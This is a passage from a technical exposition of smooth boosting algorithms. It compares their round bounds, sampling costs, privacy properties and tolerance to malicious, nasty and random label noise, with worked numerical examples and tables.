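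The projection does not undo this progress. Since E contains at least a κ share of the examples, U is itself κ-smooth, and it corresponds to a measure in the set that the booster projects onto. A theorem that Bregman proved in 1967 says that moving a point to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from any member of that set. The distance to U therefore falls by γ²/2 per round, with a total allowance of ln(1/κ), and E can exist only if

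T ≤ 2 ln(1/κ)/γ².

For κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 599, so after 600 rounds the vote misclassifies fewer than 5% of the examples.

In the proofs for MadaBoost and GiniBoost, the allowance is a constant, but each round uses up an amount proportional to the density, which may be as small as κ. In the relative-entropy proof, each round uses up γ²/2 regardless of the density, because relative entropy is measured between distributions, whose weights always sum to 1. The value of κ affects only the starting distance, and only logarithmically.

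### The bounds side by side

The table also includes LazyBregBoost, from *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell, 2020). LazyBregBoost multiplies together the updates from all the rounds so far and then projects once. The round counts are for γ = 0.1.

| Booster | Update | Rounds that suffice | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.001 | Needs γ in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
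| AdaFlat | additive, weights stop at 0 and 1 | 1/(4κ²γ²) | 10,000 | 25,000,000 | no |
| SmoothBoost | multiplicative, capped | 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) | 4,216 | 210,818 | yes |
| MadaBoost (variant with a proof) | multiplicative, capped | 2/(κγ²) | 4,000 | 200,000 | no, if advantages never rise |
| GiniBoost | multiplicative, capped | 1/(κγ²) | 2,000 | 100,000 | no |
| Kale's booster | multiplicative, projected every round | 2 ln(1/κ)/γ² | 600 | 1,382 | yes |
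| LazyBregBoost | all updates, then one projection | 16 ln(1/κ)/γ² | 4,794 | 11,053 | yes |
| AdaBoost | multiplicative, no limit | ln(1/κ)/(2γ²) | 150 | 346 | no |

On a stored training set, Kale's booster is the natural choice if γ is known. Its projection sorts the weights once, which usually takes little time compared with running the weak learner. If γ is unknown, a user can try decreasing guesses, as with SmoothBoost, and check the training error after each run. GiniBoost avoids this search, and at κ = 0.05 its bound is only about three times as large as Kale's.

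LazyBregBoost's bound is eight times that of Kale's booster, but LazyBregBoost guarantees that at least 95% of the examples end with a margin above γ, which is 0.1 here. SmoothBoost guarantees a margin of 0.048, and the proof for Kale's booster guarantees only that the vote is right.

Before Kale's work, getting a logarithmic number of rounds meant running one booster inside another. Gavinsky uses AdaFlat to raise the weak rules to a fixed accuracy, then passes the results to a second booster that reaches small errors efficiently. The combination needs on the order of log(1/κ)/γ² rounds and remains adaptive. But its limit on each example's weight is looser than 1/κ by logarithmic factors, and its final classifier is a vote over classifiers that are themselves votes. Hatano wrote in 2006 that nobody knew of a single adaptive booster with both the logarithmic round count and the 1/κ limit.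 Kale's booster does not settle the question, because it must be given γ in advance.

### The cost of drawing examples

When the booster draws fresh examples from a large pool, each round takes more work than running the weak learner once. The filtering procedure described earlier keeps each draw with probability equal to its weight, so it needs at most 1/κ draws on average to accept one example.

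The booster can often use fewer draws by dividing the measure by its largest weight and accepting each example with probability equal to its rescaled weight. The average number of draws per accepted example is then the ratio of the largest probability in D to the uniform probability. In the first round of Kale's booster, every weight is 0.05, so using the original weights would reject 95% of the draws, while using the rescaled weights accepts them all. The average reaches 1/κ only when some example's probability is at the cap.

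Suppose the weak learner needs 500 examples per round and κ is 0.05. Each round then takes at most 10,000 draws on average, so the average total is at most 6 million draws for Kale's booster over 600 rounds and about 42 million for SmoothBoost over 4,216 rounds. AdaBoost needs fewer rounds, but its average number of draws per round has no such limit. When one of 1,000 examples holds 41% of the weight, as in the earlier run, each accepted example takes about 410 draws on average, and a larger pool can require far more.

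A shorter run also reduces computation by a larger factor than it reduces the number of draws. A fresh input has no stored weight, so in round t the booster must run all t − 1 earlier rules on it. With 10,000 draws per round, 600 rounds require about 1.8 billion rule evaluations and 4,216 rounds require about 89 billion. Seven times as many rounds therefore require about fifty times as many evaluations.

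A projection booster also needs the factor c, which it cannot compute exactly without looking at every input. Barak and colleagues find c by binary search, using random draws to estimate the density for each candidate value. An estimate with relative error ζ takes on the order of 1/(κζ²) draws, which they show is close to the minimum.

### How many examples smooth boosting needs

A booster that reuses a stored sample does not need new draws in every round, but the sample has to be large enough for the final vote to work on new data. If the weak learner needs n examples to reach advantage γ, existing smooth boosters need about n/γ² examples to reach a fixed accuracy such as 99%. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for some classes of functions, no learner can reduce this number by more than logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time.

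If the weak learner succeeds on every distribution, O(n/γ) examples are enough. Smooth boosting needs more data, even though it requires less of the weak learner, because a guarantee on every distribution carries more information about the class. Suppose the rules in the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. If the labels are random, a learner that has seen n of these inputs can only guess the labels of the rest, so its accuracy under the uniform distribution on the set is at most 1/2 + n/(2d). An advantage of γ therefore requires d to be at most n/(2γ). The largest d for which such a set exists is the VC dimension of the class, and by a standard theorem, on the order of d examples are enough to reach 99% accuracy. This argument fails if the weak learner succeeds only on smooth distributions, because the d inputs may be a tiny part of the domain, and no smooth distribution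 concentrates on them.

The following class shows how the larger factor can arise. Each input is a list of 101 numbers from 1 to N. There are 101 hidden tables, each with N entries of +1 or −1. The first number selects an entry from the first table, the second number from the second table, and so on. The label is the majority of the 101 selected entries. Each selected entry matches the label about 54% of the time.

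A weak rule needs only a few times N examples. For each number in a new input, it finds a stored example with the same number in the same position, then takes the majority of those examples' labels. Each label is weak evidence about the matching table entry. Under the uniform distribution, if the tables are balanced, the majority is right about 52.5% of the time. Reaching 99% accuracy requires knowing nearly all of the 101 × N table entries. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so this takes on the order of 101 × N examples.

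With k tables instead of 101, the weak rule's advantage γ is proportional to 1/√k and the number of entries to learn is proportional to k, so the ratio between the two sample sizes grows as 1/γ². A full proof also needs a rule that beats guessing on every smooth distribution, which is much harder to show than the uniform case.

A weak learner for this class that succeeded on every distribution would need on the order of N/γ examples, by the argument about d inputs above. Multiplying by the overhead of 1/γ gives N/γ² again. Comparing only the overheads can therefore mislead, because they multiply different sample sizes.

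The difference also matters less in practice. The O(n/γ) figure comes from a learner that searches for any rule in the class consistent with its sample, which can take infeasibly long. The known efficient boosters for arbitrary distributions, including AdaBoost, also need about n/γ² examples. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether such a booster could reach n/γ.

### Private and replicable boosting

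If the training examples are people's records, the limit on the weights can matter more than the number of rounds. Differential privacy requires that replacing one record barely changes the probability of any set of outputs. Formally, the set's probability on either data set is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus a small δ.

Smoothness limits how far one example can shift the weights. Suppose that two data sets differ in a single example and the rules so far are the same. In LazyBregBoost, every other example has the same weight before the projection in both cases, and the two projections differ only in the factor c. If the new example ends up with more weight than the old one did, the total weight of the others falls by the difference. That difference is at most 1 out of a total of κm, so the distribution moves by at most 1/(κm), which is 2% for 1,000 examples and κ = 0.05.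 Replacing the AdaBoost example that held 41% of the weight could move the distribution by up to 41%.

Bun and colleagues recompute the weights from the list of rules in every round, so that the booster stores nothing else that could reveal a record. In Kale's version, this recomputation would require one projection for every earlier round, and each projection would depend on the replaced record. Bun and colleagues write that this would keep the booster correct but ruin its privacy, so LazyBregBoost projects only once, after all the updates.

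The weak learner also has to be private. For data that a plane separates with a margin, Bun and colleagues take the weighted average of the input vectors, each multiplied by its label, and add random noise. If the vectors have length at most 1, replacing one record moves this average by at most 4/(κm). With a million records, κ = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate, their formulas give ε of about 3.1 with δ equal to one in a million over 4,794 rounds. The noise typically changes a rule's advantage by about 0.005. With 100,000 records, ε is about 44, which gives no meaningful privacy protection. Raising κ to 0.1 with a million records lowers ε to 1.3 but doubles the permitted training error.

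For private learning, a user should choose the largest κ that the task allows and a booster that runs for a fixed number of rounds. SmoothBoost's weights are equally insensitive to a single record, but its stopping test uses the data directly, so that test would need its own noise.

Replicability, a related requirement, means that two runs of an algorithm on fresh samples from the same source, with the same internal random choices, usually return exactly the same classifier. Blanc and colleagues name smoothness as the property behind the replicable booster that Impagliazzo and others published in 2022. If the weights depend only on the rules so far, two runs with the same rules assign the same weight to every possible input, including inputs that only one of them has seen. Smoothness then limits how many fresh examples each run must draw to sample from that common distribution. The weak learner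 must also be replicable, since one differing rule would make the two runs diverge.

### QuantumBoost

QuantumBoost (Abbas and colleagues, 2025) is Kale's booster with quantum subroutines for drawing examples and estimating c. It also projects less often, once every 1/γ rounds. In the relative-entropy proof, each round gains at least γ²/2, and an approximate projection with relative error ζ can reduce the total gain by up to ζ. A booster that projects every round therefore needs ζ of about γ²/4, which is 0.0025 for γ = 0.1, while one that projects every tenth round can use ζ = 0.025. With ordinary sampling, the larger ζ means each estimate needs a hundredth as many draws, and the booster makes a tenth as many projections. The bound on the number of rounds is 4 ln(1/κ)/γ², or 1,199 for γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05.

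Skipping projections loosens the limit on each example's weight until the next projection. Nine updates without a projection can reduce the density to 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its previous value. An example may then have up to 52 times its uniform share of the weight instead of 20, and the weak learner must handle those weightings too.

Abbas and colleagues describe QuantumBoost as, to their knowledge, the first booster of any kind to use lazy projection. They do not cite LazyBregBoost, which appeared five years earlier. LazyBregBoost still projects once in every round, so the claim is defensible only if "lazy projection" means leaving most rounds without a projection, as QuantumBoost does. They credit Deep Think, a language model from Google DeepMind, with noticing that their original proof would fail and that relative entropy between distributions would work.

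The quantum version is faster only in some cases. Its running time grows as W/(√κγ⁴), where W is the weak learner's running time, and the corresponding term for Kale's booster is W/(κγ²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 45,000W and 2,000W at κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. Kale's booster has further terms for handling the training set and the projections, the largest of which is about 20 million at these settings, so QuantumBoost is faster when the weak learner is fast or κ is very small. QuantumBoost also needs a memory that a quantum computer can query in superposition, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge is very hard to build.

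## Setting the weight limit when an adversary corrupts examples

With clean data, the choice of κ trades accuracy against running time. If an adversary has corrupted some of the examples, κ must also be large enough that the corrupted examples cannot hold more of the weight than the weak learner can tolerate.

The usual model of such corruption is malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, it gets a clean one with probability 1 − η, drawn from the true distribution and correctly labelled. With probability η it gets a dirty one, for which an adversary chooses both the input and the label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm. The learner must find a rule with error at most ε on clean examples. In a stronger version, the adversary sees the whole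 sample before it chooses the replacements, but it can replace only randomly selected examples. Servedio's results hold in both versions.

### How much weight dirty examples can hold

Suppose a share η of the m training examples is dirty. A κ-smooth distribution gives each of these ηm examples at most 1/(κm) of the weight, so together they hold at most

ηm × 1/(κm) = η/κ.

The adversary can get close to this bound. In SmoothBoost, an example that the rules keep misclassifying stays at weight 1, and the adversary can easily make accurate rules misclassify an example by giving it the wrong label. If all the dirty examples are still at weight 1 when the density has fallen to κ, they hold exactly η/κ of the total weight.

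Servedio illustrates the bound with a weak learner that tolerates 10% dirty examples and data in which 1% are dirty. A cap of 10/m, which is κ = 0.1, limits the dirty examples to at most 10% of the weight, so the learner succeeds in every round. With a cap of 20/m, the dirty examples could hold 20% of the weight, and the learner's guarantee would no longer apply. With AdaBoost and an advantage of exactly 0.1 per round, ten dirty examples in 1,000 would hold more than 10% of the weight after being misclassified in eleven consecutive rounds.

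The cap that protects the learner also limits the accuracy that SmoothBoost can guarantee, because the same κ bounds the training error. In this example κ must be at least 0.1, so the proof gives a training error just under 10%, ten times the noise rate, though the vote may do better in practice. In general, if the learner tolerates a dirty share τ of the weight, κ must be at least η/τ. To prove a training error of ε, κ must be at most ε. Both conditions can hold only if η is at most ετ, so halving the target error also halves the highest noise rate that the method can handle.

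A more tolerant weak learner allows a smaller κ, but κ still can't be arbitrarily small. As in the earlier case of 30 examples that the rules never get right, a rule that misses every dirty example can't have an advantage of γ if those examples hold more than 1/2 − γ of the weight. With 1% noise and γ = 0.1, κ must be at least 0.025 to keep their weight within that limit.

SmoothBoost needs an advantage on the whole weighted sample, including the dirty examples, but a noise-tolerant learner may guarantee one only on clean data. If dirty examples carry 10% of the weight, and a rule is right on 60% of the clean weight and wrong on all of the dirty weight, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The user should then set γ to 0.04, rather than to 0.1, the rule's advantage on the clean data.

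Because η is a probability, the number of dirty examples varies from sample to sample. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 has more than ten dirty examples about 42% of the time, and κ = 0.1 is then slightly too small. With κ = 0.2, the learner can tolerate up to twenty dirty examples, and the chance of getting more than twenty is below 0.2%.

### Halfspaces with a gap

Servedio applies the method to linear threshold rules, or halfspaces, which label an input vector x by the sign of u·x for some fixed vector u. All inputs, clean or dirty, have length at most R. Every clean input also satisfies |u·x| ≥ ξ, which leaves a gap around the plane separating the two labels where only dirty inputs may lie. The ratio r = ξ/(R‖u‖) is the width of the gap on either side of the plane as a fraction of R. If r is 0.2, every clean input is at least a fifth of R from the plane.

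The weak learner takes the same weighted average of inputs times labels as in private boosting, but without the added noise,

z = D(1)y₁x₁ + … + D(m)yₘxₘ.

It returns the rule h(x) = z·x/(R‖z‖), whose outputs lie between −1 and +1. If every label is right, all the vectors yᵢxᵢ lie on the same side of the plane as u, so their average points roughly in u's direction.

Dirty examples can pull the average away from u, and the proof bounds how far. The correlation of h with the labels is z·z/(R‖z‖) = ‖z‖/R, so it is enough to show that z is long. Its length is at least z·u/‖u‖. Each example adds its weight times yᵢ(u·xᵢ) to z·u. For a clean example yᵢ(u·xᵢ) is at least ξ, while for a dirty one it may be as low as −R‖u‖. If the dirty examples hold a share d of the weight, the correlation is therefore at least

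(1 − d)r − d.

With no dirty examples, the correlation is r, which is an advantage of r/2. Each unit of dirty weight can cancel the contribution of 1/r units of clean weight, or five units when r is 0.2. Servedio limits the dirty weight d to at most r/4. This reduces the correlation by at most half, so the advantage is still at least r/4.

The booster's weights affect this proof only through d. Under a κ-smooth distribution, d is at most the dirty share of the sample divided by κ, so the learner keeps its advantage in every round as long as the dirty share is at most κr/4. Servedio sets κ to ε/4 and γ to r/4. The table gives the resulting quantities for a target error ε = 0.08 and a gap r = 0.2.

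| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight limit κ | ε/4 | 0.02 |
| Advantage γ | r/4 | 0.05 |
| Margin θ | γ/(2 + γ) | 0.024 |
| Dirty share of the weight that the learner tolerates | r/4 | 5% |
| Dirty share of the sample | εr/16 | 0.1% |
| Noise rate η | εr/32 | 0.05% |
| Most rounds | 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) | about 41,000 |

The permitted noise rate is half the permitted dirty share because a sample can, by chance, contain more dirty examples than expected. This allowance is sufficient if the sample has at least (96/(εr)) ln(2/δ) examples, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, that is about 22,000 examples, of which 11 are dirty on average and the learner can tolerate 22.

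When the loop stops, fewer than ε/4 of the training examples have a margin of θ or less. At least half of the sample is clean, so at most ε/2 of the clean examples have margins this small. The rest of the allowed error covers the difference between the training sample and new data, and bounding that difference requires the margin. The vote is an average of linear rules, so it is also linear, and a theorem of Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor bounds the error of such rules on new data in terms of the share of examples with small margins. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of coordinates. The required sample size grows as 1/(εr)², up to logarithmic factors.

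The constants in that theorem are so large that, at these settings and with inputs of 100 coordinates, the bound requires trillions of examples. The theorem therefore shows how the sample size grows with ε and r, but it is not useful for choosing a sample size.

The right way to measure length depends on the target rule. So far, length has meant Euclidean length, but Servedio's proof covers a family of measures. With the measure at the other end of the family, R is the largest absolute value that any coordinate can take, ‖u‖ is the sum of the absolute values of u's coordinates, and the weak learner picks the single coordinate that best matches the labels. Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates of +1 or −1, and the label is the majority of three of them. Then r is about 0.018 with Euclidean length and 1/3 with the other measure, so for ε = 0.08 switching to the other measure raises the permitted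 noise rate from about 0.005% to 0.083%.

The Perceptron and Winnow, two much older algorithms that process examples one at a time, correspond to these two measures. Servedio converts them to the same setting and gets essentially the same noise rates and sample sizes, so smooth boosting doesn't improve on them for halfspaces. Its advantage is that it can use any weak learner with some tolerance for noise. An earlier version of Servedio's algorithms used AdaBoost and did not appear to work under malicious noise.

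### The general ceiling on noise

A noise rate of 0.05% is very low for a target error of 8%. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no algorithm, however slow, can reach error ε for every distribution if the malicious noise rate is above ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.08, this bound is about 7.4%, nearly 150 times the 0.05% rate.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a version of their proof that uses only two inputs, a common one with probability 1 − ε and a rare one with probability ε. Two candidate rules differ only on the rare input. Whenever the adversary is allowed to replace an example, it supplies the rare input with the wrong label.

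The rare input then arrives with the right label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.08 and η = 7.4%, a sample of 1,000 contains on average 852 copies of the common input and 74 copies of the rare input with each label. The learner gets the same mixture whichever rule is true, so more data doesn't help. If it picks the wrong rule, it misclassifies the rare input, which is 8% of the clean distribution. At higher noise rates, the adversary can create the same confusion by using some of its turns to supply clean examples.

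With unlimited computing time, a learner can get close to this ceiling by searching the whole class for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. This search usually takes far too long, so the open question is how close an efficient algorithm can get.

For Servedio's method, part of the shortfall comes from generous allowances in the proof. The permitted noise rate is ε/160. The allowances account for a factor of 32: 4 from setting κ to ε/4, 4 from keeping the dirty weight to r/4, and 2 from the allowance for chance. The remaining factor of 5 is 1/r. Without any of the allowances, the limit for this argument would be about 1.3%, because a dirty share of r/(1 + r), here one sixth, is enough to reduce the bound on the correlation to zero. Reaching 7.4% would take a different weak learner or a different argument.

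The ceiling also applies only if the learner must commit to one answer for each input. With such fixed answers, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at noise rate η is about η/(1 − η). Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that allowing random answers halves this error. In the two-input example, tossing a coin on the rare input gives an error of 4% under either rule. Blanc also shows that fixed answers can achieve the same improvement when no single input has a substantial probability. His algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, so it doesn't remove the computational obstacle.

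### Why no booster can be much smoother

Servedio uses the ceiling on noise to prove that no booster can have a much tighter cap than SmoothBoost. Suppose a booster guaranteed the same training error κ but never gave any example more than 1/(64κm) of the weight, 64 times less than SmoothBoost's cap. It could then learn from data with more noise than the ceiling allows, which is impossible.

The proof uses the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label is either the first coordinate or the second, and the learner doesn't know which. These two rules agree on two inputs and disagree on the other two, so Kearns and Li's upper bound on the tolerable noise rate applies. With the single-coordinate measure of length, r is 1, and the weak learner has an advantage of at least 1/4 as long as dirty examples have at most a quarter of the weight.

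Let the noise rate be 2ε and set κ to ε/4.

1. In a large sample, at most 4εm examples are dirty, except with small probability.
2. The hypothetical cap is 1/(64κm) = 1/(16εm), so the dirty examples hold at most a quarter of the weight.
3. The weak learner therefore succeeds in every round, and the final vote misclassifies at most a fraction ε/4 of the sample, which is at most ε/2 of the clean examples.
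4. There are only four possible inputs, so with enough examples the vote's error on the true distribution is at most ε.

But 2ε is above the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε), so such a booster can't exist. With ε = 0.04, for example, it would reach 4% error when trained on data with 8% noise, but the ceiling is 3.8% noise.

The factor of 64 comes from loose estimates, as in the halfspace proof. By the earlier counting argument, no booster's cap can be more than about twice as tight as SmoothBoost's when γ is small. Servedio's proof is interesting mainly because it derives a limit on boosting from a limit on learning from noisy data.

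### When the adversary picks the examples to corrupt

Under malicious noise, the adversary may replace only randomly selected examples. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and chooses which examples to replace. The number of replacements follows the same distribution in both models, so a noise rate of 1% means about ten corrupted examples in 1,000.

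Unlike malicious noise, which replaces examples at random, a nasty adversary can choose which examples to remove. Suppose ten of the 1,000 clean examples come from a rare but important group. Malicious noise at a rate of 1% would replace one of these ten in about 10% of samples. A nasty adversary with the same rate can replace all ten in a single sample, leaving the learner with no clean examples from that group.

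The η/κ bound still holds because it depends only on how many examples are corrupted, so a smooth booster still limits their influence on the weak learner. But the remaining clean examples no longer represent the true distribution, so low error on them doesn't by itself guarantee low error on new data.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, show that nasty noise raises the error only slightly more than malicious noise does if the learner works for every distribution. If an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm reaches about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. With ε = 8% and η = 0.05%, the error rises from 8% to about 8.05%.

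The main idea is to treat the adversary as first removing a share η of the clean distribution and then adding the same amount of dirty data. The remaining clean part is another distribution over correctly labelled examples, and the learner works for every distribution, so it reaches error ε on that part. At worst, the learner is wrong on everything the adversary removed, which adds η to its error.

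This argument applies to an adversary that must choose its plan before anyone draws the sample. To handle one that sees the sample first, the new algorithm collects a much larger sample and runs the old algorithm on a random part of it, so the adversary can't tell which examples the old algorithm will use. The size of the larger sample grows as the fourth power of the original size, so if the old algorithm needs 10,000 examples, the new one needs 10¹⁶, before counting any other factors.

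Reducing the chance of failure is also harder under nasty noise. The usual method trains several rules on separate parts of the data and keeps the one that does best on a part held back for testing. A nasty adversary sees all the data, including the test part, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues give an example in which this method fails. Their replacement shuffles the data, trains one rule on each part, and answers each new input with a rule picked at random.

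Boosting can turn any weak learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate τ into a strong learner that tolerates nasty noise, with error ε at a noise rate proportional to τε. This noise rate has the same form as the condition η ≤ ετ for malicious noise.

The extra η in the error is unavoidable. Blanc's optimal error for malicious noise is ½·η/(1 − η), and the conversion turns it into 3η/2. He proves that no learner that works for every distribution can get an error below 3η/2 under nasty noise. The table gives the lowest achievable errors, with values for a noise rate of 1%.

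| Noise | Fixed answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η), or 1.01% | half of that, or 0.505% |
| Nasty, distribution unknown | 2η, or 2% | 3η/2, or 1.5% |
| Nasty, distribution known | 2η, or 2% | η, or 1% |

### Why a known distribution changes the result

Many learning algorithms have guarantees only for one known distribution, often the uniform one. The conversion fails for these algorithms because once the adversary has removed part of the data, the rest no longer follows that distribution.

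Nasty noise can be harder to learn from than malicious noise, not just harder to analyze. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography requires), Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct classes for which efficient algorithms can tolerate a higher rate of malicious noise than of nasty noise, by as large a factor as one likes. For a factor of 100, an efficient algorithm can learn the class under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/100.

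In this construction, some inputs reveal the bits of a hidden codeword, and the labels of the other inputs look random to anyone who doesn't know it. A malicious adversary can add an example with the wrong bit, but the example with the right bit usually remains. The learner then sees the contradiction, knows that the bit is unreliable, and treats it as missing. The code lets the learner recover a short list of candidate codewords even when many bits are missing, and the learner can test these candidates on the other inputs.

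A nasty adversary can replace the examples that show the right bit, so the learner sees no contradiction. Every codeword consists mostly of 0s. If the adversary changes the few 1s to 0s, all the codewords look the same and the learner cannot tell them apart.

The malicious-noise learner in this construction succeeds because it uses contradictory examples. For algorithms that ignore contradictions, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is much smaller. If adding the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the sample never changes an algorithm's output, then tolerance for malicious noise at rate η implies tolerance for nasty noise at any rate below η/2. A plain average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has this property, since the two examples cancel. SmoothBoost generally does not, even with the averaging learner, because after the first round the copy that the rule got wrong usually has more weight than the other.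 A user who relies on a known distribution therefore can't assume that SmoothBoost's tolerance for malicious noise carries over to nasty noise.

### Halfspaces without a gap

Servedio's application assumes a gap between the inputs and the separating plane, which is a strong assumption because real inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the plane. A general method due to Kearns and Li doesn't require a gap and works for any distribution. It trains on small random subsamples until one contains no dirty examples. For a learner that needs 1,000 clean examples, a noise rate of 0.69% leaves about one subsample in 1,000 clean, so the method needs about 1,000 attempts on average. For halfspaces in n dimensions, it tolerates a noise rate of order ε/n, which is very low when n is large.

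Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, get much better dependence on n by making assumptions about the distribution. Their first case is inputs spread uniformly over a ball. Dirty examples distort an average most when they all pull it in the same direction, which also makes the variance in that direction unusually large. The algorithm finds the direction of largest variance, removes the examples that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has an unusually large variance. A plain average of the remaining examples is then accurate enough without boosting.

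Boosting becomes necessary for a broader family, the isotropic log-concave distributions. These have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, and a density whose logarithm is concave. The family includes the Gaussian distribution and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution on any convex body. For these distributions, the average gives only a weak rule even when the data are clean. Klivans and colleagues therefore remove outliers inside the weak learner and apply a smooth booster to that learner.

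In the proof, the weight limit keeps the corrupted examples' share of the weight to at most η/ε. It also keeps extreme inputs rare, because an event with probability P under the original distribution has probability at most P/ε under the booster's distribution. If extreme inputs were common, the outlier removal could discard many clean examples.

Third, the weight limit substitutes for a gap between the examples and the separating plane. Suppose ε = 0.08, and consider the slab of inputs within 0.02 of the plane. Under any isotropic log-concave distribution, this slab has probability at most 4%. The booster can multiply that by at most 1/0.08 = 12.5, so at least half of its weight stays outside the slab, and the weighted average distance from the plane is at least 0.01. Without a limit, a booster could put nearly all the weight on inputs next to the plane, where the average of the examples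 gives little information about the plane's direction.

The resulting advantage is very small, of order ε²/(n log(n/ε)). SmoothBoost's bound on the number of rounds then grows roughly as n²/ε⁵, so the running time is polynomial but impractical. The table compares the noise rates, leaving out constant factors.

| Clean inputs | Method | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | Random subsamples | ε/n |
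| Any distribution with a gap r | SmoothBoost with averaging | εr |
| Uniform on a ball | Averaging | ε/√n |
| Uniform on a ball | Averaging after removing pairs that are too close together | ε/(n log(n/ε))^¼ |
| Uniform on a ball | Outlier removal, then averaging | ε²/log(n/ε) |
| Isotropic log-concave | Smooth boosting with outlier removal in every round | ε³/log²(n/ε) |

The last row has a higher power of ε than the row above it partly because boosting can raise the dirty share from η to η/ε. The outlier-removal bounds improve on the older ones only when n is very large compared with 1/ε. For the uniform distribution with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, ε²/log(n/ε) exceeds the older bound of ε/(n log(n/ε))^¼ only above about 100 million dimensions.

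If the adversary can change labels but not inputs, the outlier removal is unnecessary. Smooth boosting with plain averaging then tolerates a noise rate of order ε³/log(1/ε), independent of n.

More recent algorithms rely on stronger assumptions about the data. According to *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), the best known efficient algorithms tolerated noise only in proportion to the target error ε until two papers, from 2020 and 2025, assumed that the inputs are concentrated and have a large margin. The 2020 paper handles corrupted labels at a constant rate and the other handles malicious noise at a constant rate, so the same noise rate is acceptable whether the target error is 8% or 0.1%. The sparse halfspaces paper extends this to rules that use only s of the d coordinates, and the number of examples it needs grows as s² log⁵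 d.

A constant rate is consistent with Kearns and Li's ceiling, which applies to learners that must work for every distribution. The added assumptions must exclude distributions like the one with two inputs, where the rules differ on only a small share of the data. The η/κ bound alone can't give such a result, because at a fixed noise rate η, κ must be at least η/τ. The training error a smooth booster can guarantee therefore never falls below η/τ, however many examples it has.

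## Random label errors and data that no rule fits

Most label errors are accidents. Under random classification noise, each label has the same probability η < 1/2 of being wrong, independently of the input and the other labels, and the inputs are uncorrupted. A malicious adversary could produce this pattern, so a booster that tolerates malicious noise at some rate also tolerates random flips at that rate.

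Bun and colleagues prove that their private booster for halfspaces tolerates random label flips at a rate proportional to the target error times the gap, and Servedio's rate for malicious noise has the same form. The known proofs for smooth boosters don't show that they tolerate far more random noise than malicious noise, though one might hope for this because no adversary chooses the random flips.

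### AdaBoost on mislabelled data

Early evidence on how random label errors affect AdaBoost comes from Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999). It compared AdaBoost with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and lets the trees vote. The experiments used 33 public data sets and built the trees with C4.5. Bagging used 200 trees and AdaBoost at most 100. On nine of the data sets, Dietterich then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones. The table counts the data sets on which AdaBoost did significantly better than bagging, significantly worse, or neither.

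| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties |

The significance test finds differences somewhat too often, and Dietterich chose these nine data sets because some of the methods had already differed on them. The test labels also contained errors. But these problems probably don't explain the change from five wins over bagging to six losses.

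Dietterich also tracked the weights on one data set, where 560 of the 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. These examples, a fifth of the data, soon held half of the total weight. This may be because AdaBoost reweights the data after each round so that the examples the latest rule missed hold exactly half of the weight. If a tree is right on the clean examples and wrong on the mislabelled ones, the mislabelled ones therefore get half of the weight.

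Dietterich's result is weaker evidence for a weight limit than it may seem, because at a noise rate of 20%, a limit loose enough to allow an accurate vote is too loose to rule out what he saw. When half of the weight is on the mislabeled fifth of the examples, each of them has on average only 2.5 times its uniform share, and a limit of κ = 0.05 allows 20 times. The η/κ bound keeps the weight on wrong labels below half only if κ is above 0.4, and the booster's bound on training error is then above 40%.

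### A theorem about convex potentials

AdaBoost and many of its relatives choose a weighted vote F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … to minimise a total loss. Each example (x, y) adds φ(yF(x)) to this loss, where φ is a decreasing function called the potential. Each round changes the voting weight αᵢ that lowers the total loss fastest. The weight of an example is the steepness of φ at its current value of yF(x).

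AdaBoost's potential is φ(z) = e^(−z), which gets steeper without limit as z becomes more negative. MadaBoost's potential is e^(−z) for positive z and 1 − z for negative z. Its slope is never steeper than 1, which caps the weights. Both potentials are convex and decreasing, so they never get steeper as z rises.

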